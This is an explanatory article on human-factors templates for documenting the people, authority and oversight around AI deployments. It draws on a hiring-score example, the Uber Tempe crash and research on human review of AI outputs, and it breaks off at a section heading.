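# Human-factors templates for specifying AI deployments: operators, authority, responsibility and organisation

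## What is a human-factors template for an AI deployment?

A human-factors template is a form that records the people, organisation and oversight around an AI system in one deployment. A deployment is one AI system used for a stated task, by stated people, in a stated organisation. Whoever plans the deployment completes the form before anyone assesses the deployment, so that test results and safety claims refer to a known set of people and procedures.

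*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that transcribes job applicants' recorded video interviews and gives each applicant a suitability score between 0 and 100 percent. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. In the paper's example, the scores go to a hiring manager who has training in judging applicants and some training on the system, and who may ignore the score when deciding whom to invite. If a score of 35 percent looks doubtful, the manager can watch the recording and invite the applicant anyway. A second employer might buy the same system but send the scores to a clerk who has no training in selection, has two hundred files to clear by evening, and must reject everyone below 50 percent. The system would make the same mistake there, but the clerk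 could not invite the applicant to an interview.

### The people and the two layers

Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the discipline that studies differences of this kind and designs for them. MHRA, the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, defines the term in its *Guidance on applying human factors and usability engineering to medical devices* (2021) as how a person will interact with the systems around them, including technology. That interaction depends on the design of the technology, the person's education and training, and the place where they use the technology.

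Specialists often speak of a sociotechnical system, a combination of people, technology and organisation whose results depend on how the parts interact. Vatn and Myklebust (2026), in *Human factors in the age of AI*, analyse work in terms of these three parts and add regulation as a fourth for AI. Their "organisation" includes informal social structures as well as the official chart. The clerk's cut-off affects the applicant in the same way whether it is a written rule or a habit that everyone in the office has picked up from a predecessor.

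An operator is a person who does the task with the AI system. The manager and the clerk are both operators. An overseer is a person assigned to monitor the deployment and intervene to reduce risk. Gaube and colleagues require an organisation to designate its overseers, train them and give them a place in its structure, so a colleague who happens to notice an odd score is not an overseer.

Having a human take the last step is also not enough to ensure oversight. *Oversight of AI, can it work?*, an article from Schloss Dagstuhl, a German research centre for computer science, gives the example of a doctor who makes the diagnosis after an AI system has suggested a finding. This safeguard works only if the doctor is able and willing to review the finding critically and make the extra effort to correct it. By that standard, the clerk provides no oversight despite handling every file.

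Gaube and colleagues treat operator and overseer as roles, so one person can fill both. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its wrong outputs has both roles. In a driverless taxi, the roles are completely separate. Nobody in the car makes driving decisions, and the overseers sit in a control centre, where each screen shows several vehicles.

The two roles belong to two layers. The task layer consists of the task, the AI system, its operators and the organisation in which they work. The oversight layer consists of the overseers, their tools, their duties and the organisation that supports them. In Gaube and colleagues' example of a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans, the task layer includes reading the scans, the tool with its probability scores, the radiologists or emergency clinicians who act on those scores, and the hospital's clinical protocols and image archive.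 The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions, a clinical safety officer who monitors the tool's performance for drift, the software that logs diagnoses for audit, and the hours that the hospital sets aside for oversight.

### Four dimensions of a role

Four kinds of entry describe the people in either layer. The hiring manager's column below follows the published example, and the clerk is the hypothetical one described above.

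| Dimension | Meaning | Hiring manager | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | The knowledge and skill a role needs, and the evidence of how well its holders perform | Has training in judging applicants and some in reading the scores | Has no training in selection |
| Authority | The decisions and actions open to a person, such as overriding an output or stopping the system | Decides whom to invite; may ignore the score | Must reject below the cut-off |
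| Responsibility | The duties of a role, for which its holder has to answer | Evaluating applicants; keeping the process within the law on discrimination | Clearing the files on time |
| Procedural constraint | A rule, process or resource limit that shapes how people may act | Follows processes set by human resources; must finish quickly | Works to a fixed cut-off and a daily quota |

Authority includes discretion, which is the room a person has for their own judgement. Two managers may both have the power to invite applicants, but if only one has to give written reasons for every departure from the score, the other has more discretion and will probably use it more often.

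The dimensions are written down separately because they can easily vary independently. Even if the clerk had a degree in occupational psychology, the cut-off would still reject the applicant. Permission to overrule the score may do little good if the clerk is untrained and cannot tell a bad transcript from a bad answer. A trained clerk with permission to overrule but only ninety seconds per file is not much better off. Experts who met at Schloss Dagstuhl in 2025 discussed this last problem, in which accepting an AI system's suggestion takes far less effort than making a well-founded objection to it.

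### The safety case

Entries of this kind can contribute to a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety engineers have fixed names for the parts of a safety case, which the hiring system can illustrate. The *claim* is the statement to establish, for instance that applicants with poor audio do not lose interviews because of it. The *argument* is the reasoning that leads to the claim, here that a warning tool flags poor transcripts and the manager watches every flagged recording. The *evidence* supports the steps of the argument, and could include records of a trial in which managers caught most of the bad scores. The *context* is the setting in which the claim holds (this employer, these managers, this many applicants a week). An *assumption* is something the case takes as true without proving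 it, perhaps that managers will still have time for recordings in the busy season. A *defeater* is a specific doubt that, if true, would undermine a claim, for example that managers stop opening the recordings after a month because most warnings turn out to be false alarms. The context, assumption and defeater in this example all concern people and their working conditions.

### Earlier forms

Engineers were describing the people around machines long before AI, and one ancestor of the template is a diagram in Rasmussen's *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). The paper drew on decades of industrial safety work at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. The diagram shows the control of a hazard as six levels: the hazardous work, staff, management, company, regulators and associations, and government at the top. Laws, regulations, company policies and plans pass downwards, and each level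 adds local detail. Logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass upwards. An accident can start from any level or, more often, from several at once. In Rasmussen's analysis of the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, the people responsible for vessel design, harbour design, cargo, passengers, scheduling and running the ship had each made choices that saved money or time locally, and none of them could see how those choices combined.

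Rasmussen wanted an analyst to find every decision-maker who could affect a given hazard and ask the same four questions about each. What are this person's objectives? What information do they get about the actual state of the work? Do they have the practical know-how and formal knowledge to control it? Will they act on safety despite cost and time pressure? The 2026 template covers capability under competence, and its field for people's intentions partly covers objectives and commitment to safety.

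Rasmussen also observed that people never follow rules to the letter in practice, so a description of work that merely copies the rulebook is unreliable. Even in nuclear power plants, operators modify procedures, often rationally, because they have to manage several tasks at once and each instruction was written with only one in mind. Civil servants can strike simply by following every rule exactly. An accurate entry under procedural constraint therefore has to cover workload and time as well as the official procedure.

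A second ancestor of the template is the description of the *context of use*, which comes from usability standards. The International Organization for Standardization's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018) defines this context as the combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment, including the social and organisational environment. It treats usability as an outcome of use by specified users in a specified context rather than an attribute of the product, so nobody can state how usable a product is without first stating for whom. "User" includes people who operate a system, people who use its output, and people who maintain it or train others.

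Under a companion standard, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2014), a written context-of-use description covers the user groups and other stakeholders, each user group's characteristics, goals and tasks, and the environments in which they use the system. A draft revision from ISO has a separate heading for each group's roles and responsibilities, which are similar to the topics the template covers.

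Makers of medical devices write a *use specification*. The International Electrotechnical Commission's standard *Medical devices* (2020) makes this the first step in its process, before the search for possible use errors and hazards and well before any evaluation of the interface. According to the consultancy Emergo by UL (2020), the specification covers the medical indication, the profile of the intended users, the environments of use, the patient population and the device's operating principles. For user profiles, the MHRA lists age, size, strength, cognitive ability and training among the features that human factors work considers. It also asks manufacturers to think about distractions, lighting and urgency in the place of use. This care makes sense because patients and relatives with no clinical training now use quite complex devices at home.

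In defence human factors work, a *target audience description* sets out who will operate, maintain and support a piece of equipment, how many of them there will be, and their physical characteristics, skills, experience and training. The designer then has to fit the equipment to the people the service actually has.

These forms describe the user's competence thoroughly but authority less so. None of the five items in Emergo by UL's list covers what the user may decide, so a nurse who may override an infusion pump and a nurse who may not could share one user profile. That omission may be tolerable for an infusion pump, because the hospital's rules settle who may override it and the pump mostly does what the nurse sets it to do. It is less tolerable for a system that recommends decisions, as the clerk's case shows. The purpose also differs, because a use specification helps a manufacturer design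 one device for many hospitals, while a deployment template describes one workplace.

### The Dagstuhl seminar and the 2026 template

Vatn and Myklebust, writing in a safety engineers' newsletter in May 2026, found no human-factors standards specific to the development and assessment of modern AI systems, and called the gap significant and unresolved. Academic researchers, rather than a standards body, produced the template that comes closest to filling it.

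The template goes back to Dagstuhl Seminar 25272, held at Schloss Dagstuhl from 29 June to 4 July 2025. Political debate had by then made "human oversight" a familiar phrase, and the European Union's AI Act required it for high-risk systems, but the disciplines concerned had no shared account of what it was, how to implement it, or how to tell whether it worked. The seminar aimed to find the conditions under which oversight is effective. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) lists 29 participants from artificial intelligence, human-computer interaction, human factors and psychology, philosophy and ethics, and law.

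The participants split into working groups. Two groups examined concrete cases, job matching and autonomous driving, and others worked on human, technical, legal and evaluation problems. The human-factors group concluded that much of its list was familiar (attention, workload, motivation, training, undue trust in automation) and recorded the phrase "old human factors wine in a new bottle". A group on definitions concluded that an overseer's effectiveness depends on access to the relevant knowledge, the power to change what happens, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. In the closing sessions, all the participants combined these ideas into a general architecture with a task to oversee, the people who oversee it, and layers of oversight above one another.

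That framework was the seminar's main outcome, and the template is its practical form. Participants used known requirements for effective oversight to turn the framework into a set of attributes to fill in. They then revised the result over several case studies, according to Gaube and colleagues. Twenty of the participants published the template as a preprint in March 2026. It has fields for both layers and for the process that links them, and is intended for developers, deployers, auditors, regulators and researchers. They call it an initial template for documenting human oversight, but it is also a human-factors template because it has fields on operators and their organisation.

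### How it differs from a model card

One form of AI documentation is the model card, a short document that a developer publishes alongside a model. It typically covers what the model does, what data it was trained on, how it scored in tests and where it tends to fail. A card for the hiring system could report that the evaluation module was trained on 1,000 earlier applicants and that transcription is less accurate when the audio is poor. It might also name the intended users in a line or two.

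The developer writes that card once for every buyer, without knowing whether a given buyer will hand the scores to a trained manager or to a clerk with a quota. Two such employers would receive the same card, but their completed templates would differ in nearly every entry about people. The documents overlap only in the template's section on the AI system, which covers inputs, outputs and known limitations. An employer can copy much of that section from the card, but has to find out within its own organisation who will read the scores and what that person may do about them.

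## Why describe the people before testing the system?

A wrong score does harm only when it is acted on. In the hiring example, the applicant with poor audio loses an interview only when a person or an office rule turns the 35 percent score into a rejection. Harm therefore comes from the whole deployment, including its people. They stop some of the model's errors, let others through and add a few, so two employers using the same model can wrongly reject very different numbers of applicants. A test result supports a safety claim only for people like those who took part in the test, or for people whose effect on the errors has been estimated another way. Unless testers record who those people are, they cannot say which deployments their result covers.

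Simple arithmetic shows that a human check can do harm. Most of us expect one to help at least a little, so we can easily accept the argument above and still underrate it.

### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose a model handles N cases and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer looks at every output and corrects a share h of the wrong ones. The reviewer also overrides a share f of the correct ones, which turns right answers into wrong ones. The number of wrong answers at the end is:

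Undetected errors = N[e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

The part with h counts the model's errors that the reviewer missed, and the part with f counts the errors that the reviewer introduced. The following figures are invented. With 10,000 cases and an error rate of 2 percent, the model produces 200 wrong outputs and 9,800 correct ones, and without review all 200 errors remain. A thorough reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 1 percent of correct outputs misses 40 errors and adds 98, which leaves 138. A hesitant reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 0.2 percent of correct outputs leaves about 160. An erratic reviewer who also catches 30 percent but wrongly overrides 2 percent leaves 336, so the employer would have fewer errors without review.

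| Reviewer (invented figures) | Errors caught (h) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Errors left if the model is wrong in 10% of cases | Errors left at 2% | Errors left at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1,000 | 200 | 50 |
| Thorough | 80% | 1% | 290 | 138 | 110 |
| Hesitant | 30% | 0.2% | 718 | 160 | 55 |
| Erratic | 30% | 2% | 880 | 336 | 234 |

Small values of f matter this much because, at an error rate of 2 percent, there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. Review reduces the total only if f is smaller than h × e/(1 − e). At that error rate, the limit is about 1.6 percent of correct outputs for a reviewer who catches 80 percent of errors and about 0.6 percent for one who catches 30 percent.

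In the last column, where the model's error rate falls to 0.5 percent, all three reviewers make the results worse, and the thorough reviewer does more damage than the hesitant one. An employer's claim that expert review makes its system safer could therefore be true before a software update and false afterward, even with the same staff.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but a hospital might accept 98 false alarms to catch 160 brain haemorrhages. An analyst can account for this by giving each kind of error a weight. The formula also counts corrections rather than errors noticed, and a person who notices an error may not be able to correct it. The clerk who must reject everyone below 50 percent has an h and an f of zero, however many errors the clerk notices. Both values also vary with workload, fatigue and the kind of case, so they are not fixed traits of a person. Estimating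 them requires trials with real reviewers, which belong with the checks of competence.

### What experiments on human review have found

Experiments give some idea of how often real people resemble the erratic reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the main summary, and MIT Sloan (2024) announced it as the first large-scale meta-analysis of the question. It is now dated, because its experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and used the systems of that time.

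Vaccaro and colleagues started with 5,126 papers and kept the 74 that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI system did alone, and how well the two did together. These papers contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. The researchers pooled the results using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than either people alone or the AI system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

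Both results matter for a safety claim. An employer who gives an AI system to staff who used to work without one may well see fewer errors than before, but cannot assume that the staff make the system's output more accurate than it would be without them.

The average also combines opposite results. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system that was right 73 percent of the time in each task. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, four points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. Someone who knew only the AI's accuracy could not have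 predicted either result.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine, but the bird and hotel tasks differed in more than the participants' skill. The effects varied enormously between experiments, and much of that variation remains unexplained. Many participants were students or online workers, and the tasks may not resemble those in real workplaces. However, the arrangement is familiar. In more than 95 percent of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI system's output. Two popular remedies, explaining the AI's output and stating its confidence, made no significant difference on average.

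A later re-analysis of the same 74 studies gives a more hopeful reading. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the typical study gave people one session and about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback (information about whether their answers had been right). Only ten studies included conditions with outcome feedback. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in conditions without it they tended to do slightly worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero.

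The contrast was larger when people also saw explanations of the AI's output. In those cases, g was −0.31 without feedback and 0.30 with it, although the second estimate was very uncertain. None of the studies deliberately varied feedback, so the difference may be due to something else about the studies that offered it. Berger and colleagues say that only new experiments can show whether feedback was the cause.

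If they are right, the earlier average understates how well people do once they have had time to learn how a system behaves. A description of the staff would also have to cover whether they ever find out that they were wrong. A radiologist may find out from a later scan, but a hiring manager almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. Gaube and colleagues, drawing on work up to 2026, still warn that overseers miss errors and that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases of its own.

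### The test car in Tempe

A one-session experiment cannot show what happens to someone's attention over months of uneventful work. The best-documented example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. A test car run by Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash. The driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such situations,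 in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. They had also programmed it not to brake hard when it could no longer prevent a crash but only make it less severe. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own emergency braking, but Uber's set-up switched this off whenever the automated system was driving, which left the operator in the driver's seat as the last safeguard.

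The operator had completed a three-week training programme, had covered that route 73 times with the automated system driving, and had earned a reward for her performance a few months earlier. Investigators ruled out fatigue, drugs, inexperience and unfamiliarity with the system. Yet she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to respond in time, but she looked up about one second before the impact.

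The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also examined Uber. Until the autumn of 2017, two people rode in each test car, one to watch the road and the other to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It had installed a simpler tablet for logging, but the operator still had to look away from the road to use it. A camera faced the operator throughout, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever checked hers. Uber's self-driving group had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations did that job without a background in safety management.

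The investigators judged that inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a lack of measures against complacency all contributed to the crash, and that all three resulted from an inadequate safety culture. They also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests.

*Automation complacency* is the tendency of people to monitor an automated system less carefully than the job requires, typically because it seldom fails. Research cited by the NTSB found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. In the formula, h tends to fall as e falls, so the last column of the table above may make the reviewers look more reliable than they are.

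A short description of this deployment, such as "a trained operator who can take control at any time", could have been accurate and still missed the danger. The useful details were that one person did two jobs alone, with a system that usually worked, and that nobody checked whether she was watching the road. Uber's braking design depended on an attentive operator, and the company already had cameras it could have used to test that assumption. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

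Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, warns that people who know how an accident ended tend to exaggerate what those involved could have foreseen. But Uber's managers had reason to doubt, before the crash, that operators were always attentive. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they had identified 18 operators who broke the rule against using phones, and had retrained nine and dismissed nine. The crash cannot show whether a written description would have made the managers act on that doubt.

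### Deciding what to measure

A team that wants to avoid this kind of gap has to ask about the workplace before it chooses its tests. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes a method called *context specification*, in which an evaluation team asks the people who will choose, use, answer for or be affected by a system what matters to them. The team then turns their answers into defined things to measure, called constructs. For instance, a manager's worry that staff will lean on the tool and lose their skills becomes the construct "over-reliance", with a list of behaviours that would reveal it.

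Holmes and colleagues identify three failures in evaluations that skip this step. One is misattribution, in which evaluators credit or blame the model for effects of workload, incentives or the way people use it. If an employer hires better people after buying a scoring system, this may be because the employer also gave managers more time for each vacancy.

Another is reliance on brittle proxies, measures that look rigorous but stop tracking what they are supposed to measure. For example, an employer might count overrides as a sign of careful review. Of the invented reviewers above, the thorough one overrides 258 outputs in 10,000 and the erratic one 256, but the thorough one leaves 138 errors and the erratic one 336.

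The remaining failure is deciding to deploy a system based on metrics that are not reliably related to what happens to people and institutions. A system may rank past applicants very accurately, but that accuracy is a poor guide to who gets an interview if busy staff read only the first ten names.

The method's main product is a document called the *Context Brief*. It names the stakeholders, the likely uses, the constraints and habits of the workplace, and the points where someone makes a decision. It also describes how the system's behaviour could lead to good or bad outcomes, what remains uncertain, and what evidence would reduce the uncertainty. The brief overlaps heavily with a human-factors template, but puts more weight on working out what to measure and less on who holds which role.

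Holmes and colleagues illustrate the brief with a publicly owned rail company that wants to use AI to help hire controllers, a safety-critical job. The company has 1,000 employees, recruits across 20 regions and has to work quickly. The system ranks applicants, and a chatbot answers questions about them. Staff may accept a ranking, override it or refer it to someone else, but they have begun to trust the top-ranked applicants by default. The brief describes several ways the system could cause harm. Under time pressure, staff may rely too much on the ranking, or the chatbot's summary may influence their view of an applicant before they read the application. The selection criteria may also miss the skills that controllers need when trains are disrupted.

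The company is hypothetical and the example is not an experiment, and the paper calls for trials in real organisations. But the example shows why the order of work matters. Its open questions include how often staff override the ranking, in which direction, and whether anyone records it. Nobody can calculate h or f unless someone records the overrides and later checks which were right. If a team asks about overrides before the trial, it can add a log and recruit participants who work under the real time pressure. Otherwise it may have to run the trial again. Once the results are in, the team may also be tempted to describe whichever staff would make the results look good.

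An employer can run some tests before describing the people involved. Holmes and colleagues accept that computer-only tests may be enough for behaviour that does not depend on people, so the employer can measure how well a system transcribes poor audio before it knows who will read the scores. Testing for over-reliance under time pressure, however, requires observing people at work. The employer has to describe the people before any test it intends to use to conclude that the deployment is safe.

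Such a document is hard to complete well because many organisations lack staff who know how to run the interviews, and internal records are often incomplete or out of date. Holmes and colleagues suggest that language models could help to extract facts from policies and logs, but people usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to the staff. The evidence on whether templates make deployments safer needs separate treatment.

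### When the developer does not know the staff

A company that sells one system to five hundred employers cannot describe the managers and clerks at each of them. Many of these people will change jobs within a year, and some customers have not yet signed a contract. One could argue that the developer can therefore test only the model, and that everything about the people is the customer's responsibility.

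The developer can still state which people it assumes will be involved. Makers of medical devices already do this when they write a use specification for hospitals they have never visited. Systems engineers have a similar document, the *concept of operations*, which outlines an organisation's assumptions and intentions about an operation, including how it means to use people and technology. Appicharla argues that organisations running trials of automated vehicles should pay attention to this document, partly because it can reveal hazards before the trials begin.

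For the hiring system, a developer might state that its results hold for managers who are trained in selection, have at least five minutes per file, can watch the recording and are allowed to ignore the score. It could add that managers in its trial caught 80 percent of the wrong scores and wrongly overrode 1 percent of the right ones. (These figures are invented too.) An employer can compare its own office with that statement. The employer with the untrained clerk would see that the developer's result does not apply, and could train the clerk, remove the cut-off, run its own trial or decide not to use the system.

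If the developer publishes the model's error rate, an employer whose staff differ from those in the trial can use the inequality given earlier to work out the limit on wrong overrides. The employer would still have to check the error rate on its own applicants, because a firm that receives more poor recordings will see more errors.

This answer only partly meets the objection. A small employer may lack the time and expertise to check its staff against the statement. A developer also has a commercial reason to assume very capable reviewers, since any later failure then looks like the customer's fault. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that creates an illusion of control by giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. Unrealistic assumptions about reviewers can easily lead to this kind of oversight. Customers can reasonably ask the developer to show that it tested the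 system with people who fit its description, under the working conditions it describes.

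## What does the template ask, field by field?

To compare a developer's assumptions about staff with its own staff, a customer needs descriptions of both that cover the same points. The 2026 template by Gaube and colleagues lists such points. It has three parts: the task layer, the oversight layer and the *oversight process*, meaning the steps by which overseers notice a problem and act on it. Each part has four components, most with prompts that suggest what to write.

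| Part | Component | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Task layer | Task | Primary goals; risks; outcomes |
| | AI system | Core properties; functionality; inputs and outputs; level of autonomy; known limitations or failure modes |
| | Human(s) | Abilities; degree of discretion or authority; responsibilities; intentions |
| | Organisation | Hierarchical structures; rules, processes and procedural constraints |
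| Oversight layer | Oversight task | Purpose; goals; outcomes; risks |
| | Oversight technology (optional) | Properties; functionalities; failure modes; system interfaces; signals |
| | Oversight personnel | Abilities; authority; responsibility; intentions |
| | Oversight organisation | Composition; rules and procedural constraints; governance structures; reporting mechanisms; coordination; constraints |
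| Oversight process | Monitor | Signals; interpretation; frequency |
| | Assess risk | The assessment process |
| | Decide | Decision protocols; documentation |
| | Intervene | Types of intervention and their timing |

An organisation completes the oversight layer and the process separately for each kind of oversight it has: real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight of legal and contractual duties. A deployment with all three would have 4 components for the task layer and 8 for each kind of oversight, or 28 in total.

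Some prompts cover more than their names suggest. The "human(s)" component includes both the people who use the system and the people it affects, so rejected applicants belong there even though they never see a score. *Intentions* are a person's goals and priorities, which may differ from the official goal of the task. For example, a hiring manager whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly has a reason to accept a plausible score without checking it. For overseers, *responsibility* covers their duties to monitor and intervene, the thresholds at which they must act, and the procedure for passing a problem to someone else. The oversight task has its own prompt for risks because oversight can fail even when the AI system works, for example when nobody knows whom to call.

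The oversight process is a loop. Overseers monitor signals from the task layer, assess the risk against the goals of oversight, and decide whether to intervene. An intervention changes the task layer, which produces new signals. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a *signal detection task*, in which a person collects cues until there is enough evidence to act. Monitoring fails if the cues are unavailable or if the overseer misses or misreads them. To intervene, the overseer needs permission, skill, willingness and an accurate picture of the situation, and the action must be feasible at the time. A reader can use these conditions to test a completed form by checking, for each signal it lists, who sees the signal, how soon, and what that person can then do.

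### How to complete it

Gaube and colleagues wrote the template for users ranging from developers to regulators, and suggest using it in workshops, audits and design reviews. Their instructions have four steps:

1. Choose the layers that matter for the project. A system designer might cover the task and real-time oversight, while someone writing company policy might cover the task and compliance oversight.
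2. Work out which layers your organisation is mainly responsible for, and give priority to the processes it can influence.
3. Fill in the descriptive fields for the chosen layers.
4. Use those entries to set out how overseers in each layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and how often.

The prompts are examples, and users may change, add or omit them. This flexibility lets one template serve both a hospital and a control tower, but makes blanks hard to interpret. If a form has no entry for an overseer's authority, the overseer may have none, the writer may not know, or the writer may have thought it irrelevant. An organisation can avoid this by writing "none", "unknown" or "not applicable", with a reason.

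The second step can also leave a gap between organisations. A vendor that documents only its own processes may expect the employer to watch for declining performance, while the employer expects the vendor to do it. Both forms could be accurate, and someone would have to read them together to discover that nobody is monitoring performance.

One person is unlikely to know enough to complete the form. Gaube and colleagues found that detailed answers required people who work directly with the system, technical specialists, and experts in AI governance and ethics. The form's instructions do not require evidence for an entry, so "trained in the use of the system" could mean a week's course or a ten-minute video.

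### The hiring example

Gaube and colleagues tried the template in four domains. One of their completed forms covers the interview-scoring system and the hiring manager described earlier.

The form describes the task as assessing how well applicants fit a job's requirements. The stated risk is unfair discrimination, where an applicant is rated lower than their suitability deserves. The measurable outcomes are how long it takes to hire someone and how well the people hired go on to perform in the job.

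These outcomes would not detect the stated risk of discrimination, because wrongly rejected applicants have no later job performance to measure and rejecting them need not lengthen the time to hire. A better measure would be the share of rejected applicants whom a second assessor would have invited without seeing the score.

Two other entries are hard to reconcile. According to the entry on autonomy, the AI system fully automates the evaluation of applicants, but the entry on responsibilities makes the hiring manager responsible for it. Both can be true only if the manager forms a separate judgement, which no entry requires. A manager who simply accepts the scores is responsible for an evaluation that someone else's software made. The applicants do not appear under "human(s)", so the form doesn't show whether they can contest a score or re-record their answers.

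Three roles share the oversight of the system:

| Role | Signals | Duty | Possible interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager (real-time) | Warnings about transcription errors and poor audio; accents and dialects that may mislead the system | Judge whether the AI evaluation is adequate for each applicant | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Technician (systemic) | A dashboard of performance benchmarks and fairness metrics | Judge whether the system works properly for groups of applicants | Warn the other overseers; stop the AI module |
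| Compliance officer | Reports from the other overseers | Judge whether reported problems are fairness issues | Warn the other overseers; stop the AI module; suggest solutions |

The hiring manager is both operator and real-time overseer, and here the two roles conflict. The manager answers to a group leader for finishing the task quickly, but also has to slow down and question the scores. The form includes the risk that large numbers of applicants and limited time could let bad scores through, but omits how many minutes the manager has for each file. Nobody gives a second opinion on individual applicants, so if tiredness or prejudice affects the manager's decisions, it also affects the real-time oversight of those decisions.

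Gaube and colleagues report that completing the form revealed a risk of *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each of several people assumes that another will act. They say the risk became clear from documenting the roles and decision thresholds of two formally designated overseers, and conclude that the roles needed clearer definitions. However, the published form has three oversight roles and no decision thresholds, and the paper does not identify the two overseers. The two are plausibly the technician and the compliance officer, since both can stop the module.

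Suppose scores for applicants whose first language is not English begin to fall. A manager sees one applicant at a time and may attribute each low score to the applicant. The technician sees the group's average fall on the dashboard, but has to judge whether the change is critical and may think fairness is the compliance officer's job. The compliance officer has no monitoring tool and waits for a report. The module could keep underrating these applicants for months even if all three people followed the form.

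### What the example leaves out

The hiring form covers 13 of the template's 14 prompts for the task layer but only 8 of the 19 for the oversight layer, including one that it places under a different component. Gaube and colleagues deliberately left their examples uneven to show that users can adapt the template, but an employer who copied this one would also copy its gaps.

The most serious gap concerns authority. The entry for oversight personnel covers who they are, their abilities and their responsibilities, but not what they may decide. The template later lists stopping the AI module as an intervention, but a reader cannot tell whether the technician may stop it alone, needs someone's approval, or merely has the password.

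The template has a prompt for authority, so it did not cause this omission. The other worked examples, on air traffic control, insulin delivery and head scans, include an authority entry in seven of their eight oversight layers. The people involved also knew of the need. Langer and colleagues record that the Dagstuhl working group on human resources called for clarity about the authority of oversight roles, and all six members of that group co-wrote the 2026 paper.

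The working group also raised the problem of defining a "safe state" for a system that does not work in real time. A driverless taxi can reach a safe state by pulling over, but if an employer stops its hiring system, the applicants still need an answer. The published form has no entry for who then assesses them or whether anyone re-examines earlier rejections.

The process entries also give little detail. Under "assess risk", where the template prompts for a procedure, the form only repeats the main risk, that the AI evaluation may be inadequate for some applicants, and does not state how often anyone monitors the system. Under "decide", it instructs all overseers to rely on their training, their duties and their own discretion. In their general advice, Gaube and colleagues are stricter and recommend clear guidelines on whether and when to intervene.

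### Can the manager's discretion do the job?

Permission to ignore the score helps only a manager who notices something wrong with it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, tested this in an online experiment with 260 people. Participants selected candidates for two jobs using scores that seemed to come from an algorithm, and they could edit the scores. Some received racially biased scores. When the researchers asked explicitly, about 60 percent of this group had not noticed the bias. Participants with more negative attitudes towards the people they were judging were more likely to miss it.

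The group given biased scores still changed more of them than the group given unbiased scores, so people can correct some errors without recognising the pattern behind them. However, *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people advised by a racially biased AI system selected the candidates it favoured up to 90 percent of the time.

Professional recruiters may do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) scores shortlists for gender fairness, with higher scores being fairer. The AI system's recommendations alone scored at most 0.699. Shortlists that recruiters chose after reviewing those recommendations scored 0.791, not far below the 0.813 for recruiters who searched by hand. Review reduced the bias in the recommendations but did not remove it. On this evidence, an employer would be unwise to remove the manager's discretion or to rely on it as the only safeguard.

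AI can also influence a hiring decision without scoring candidates. Surati, Bellini and Black (2026), in *Resume-ing Control*, interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States in late 2025. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but by the time they decided, generative AI had often helped to define the job's requirements, write the interview rubric or summarise conversations with candidates. Many also felt they had little choice about using it, partly because their superiors wanted them to.

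The interviews depend on what recruiters remembered and were willing to admit, and they cannot show how many decisions changed. But they point to a weakness in how the form describes discretion. A manager can ignore a score of 35 percent and still judge the applicant against criteria that a chatbot drafted. A fuller entry would list every AI output the manager receives before deciding and state which ones the manager can realistically do without. The organisation entry should also record any instruction from above to use the system.

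### The warning tool and the fallback

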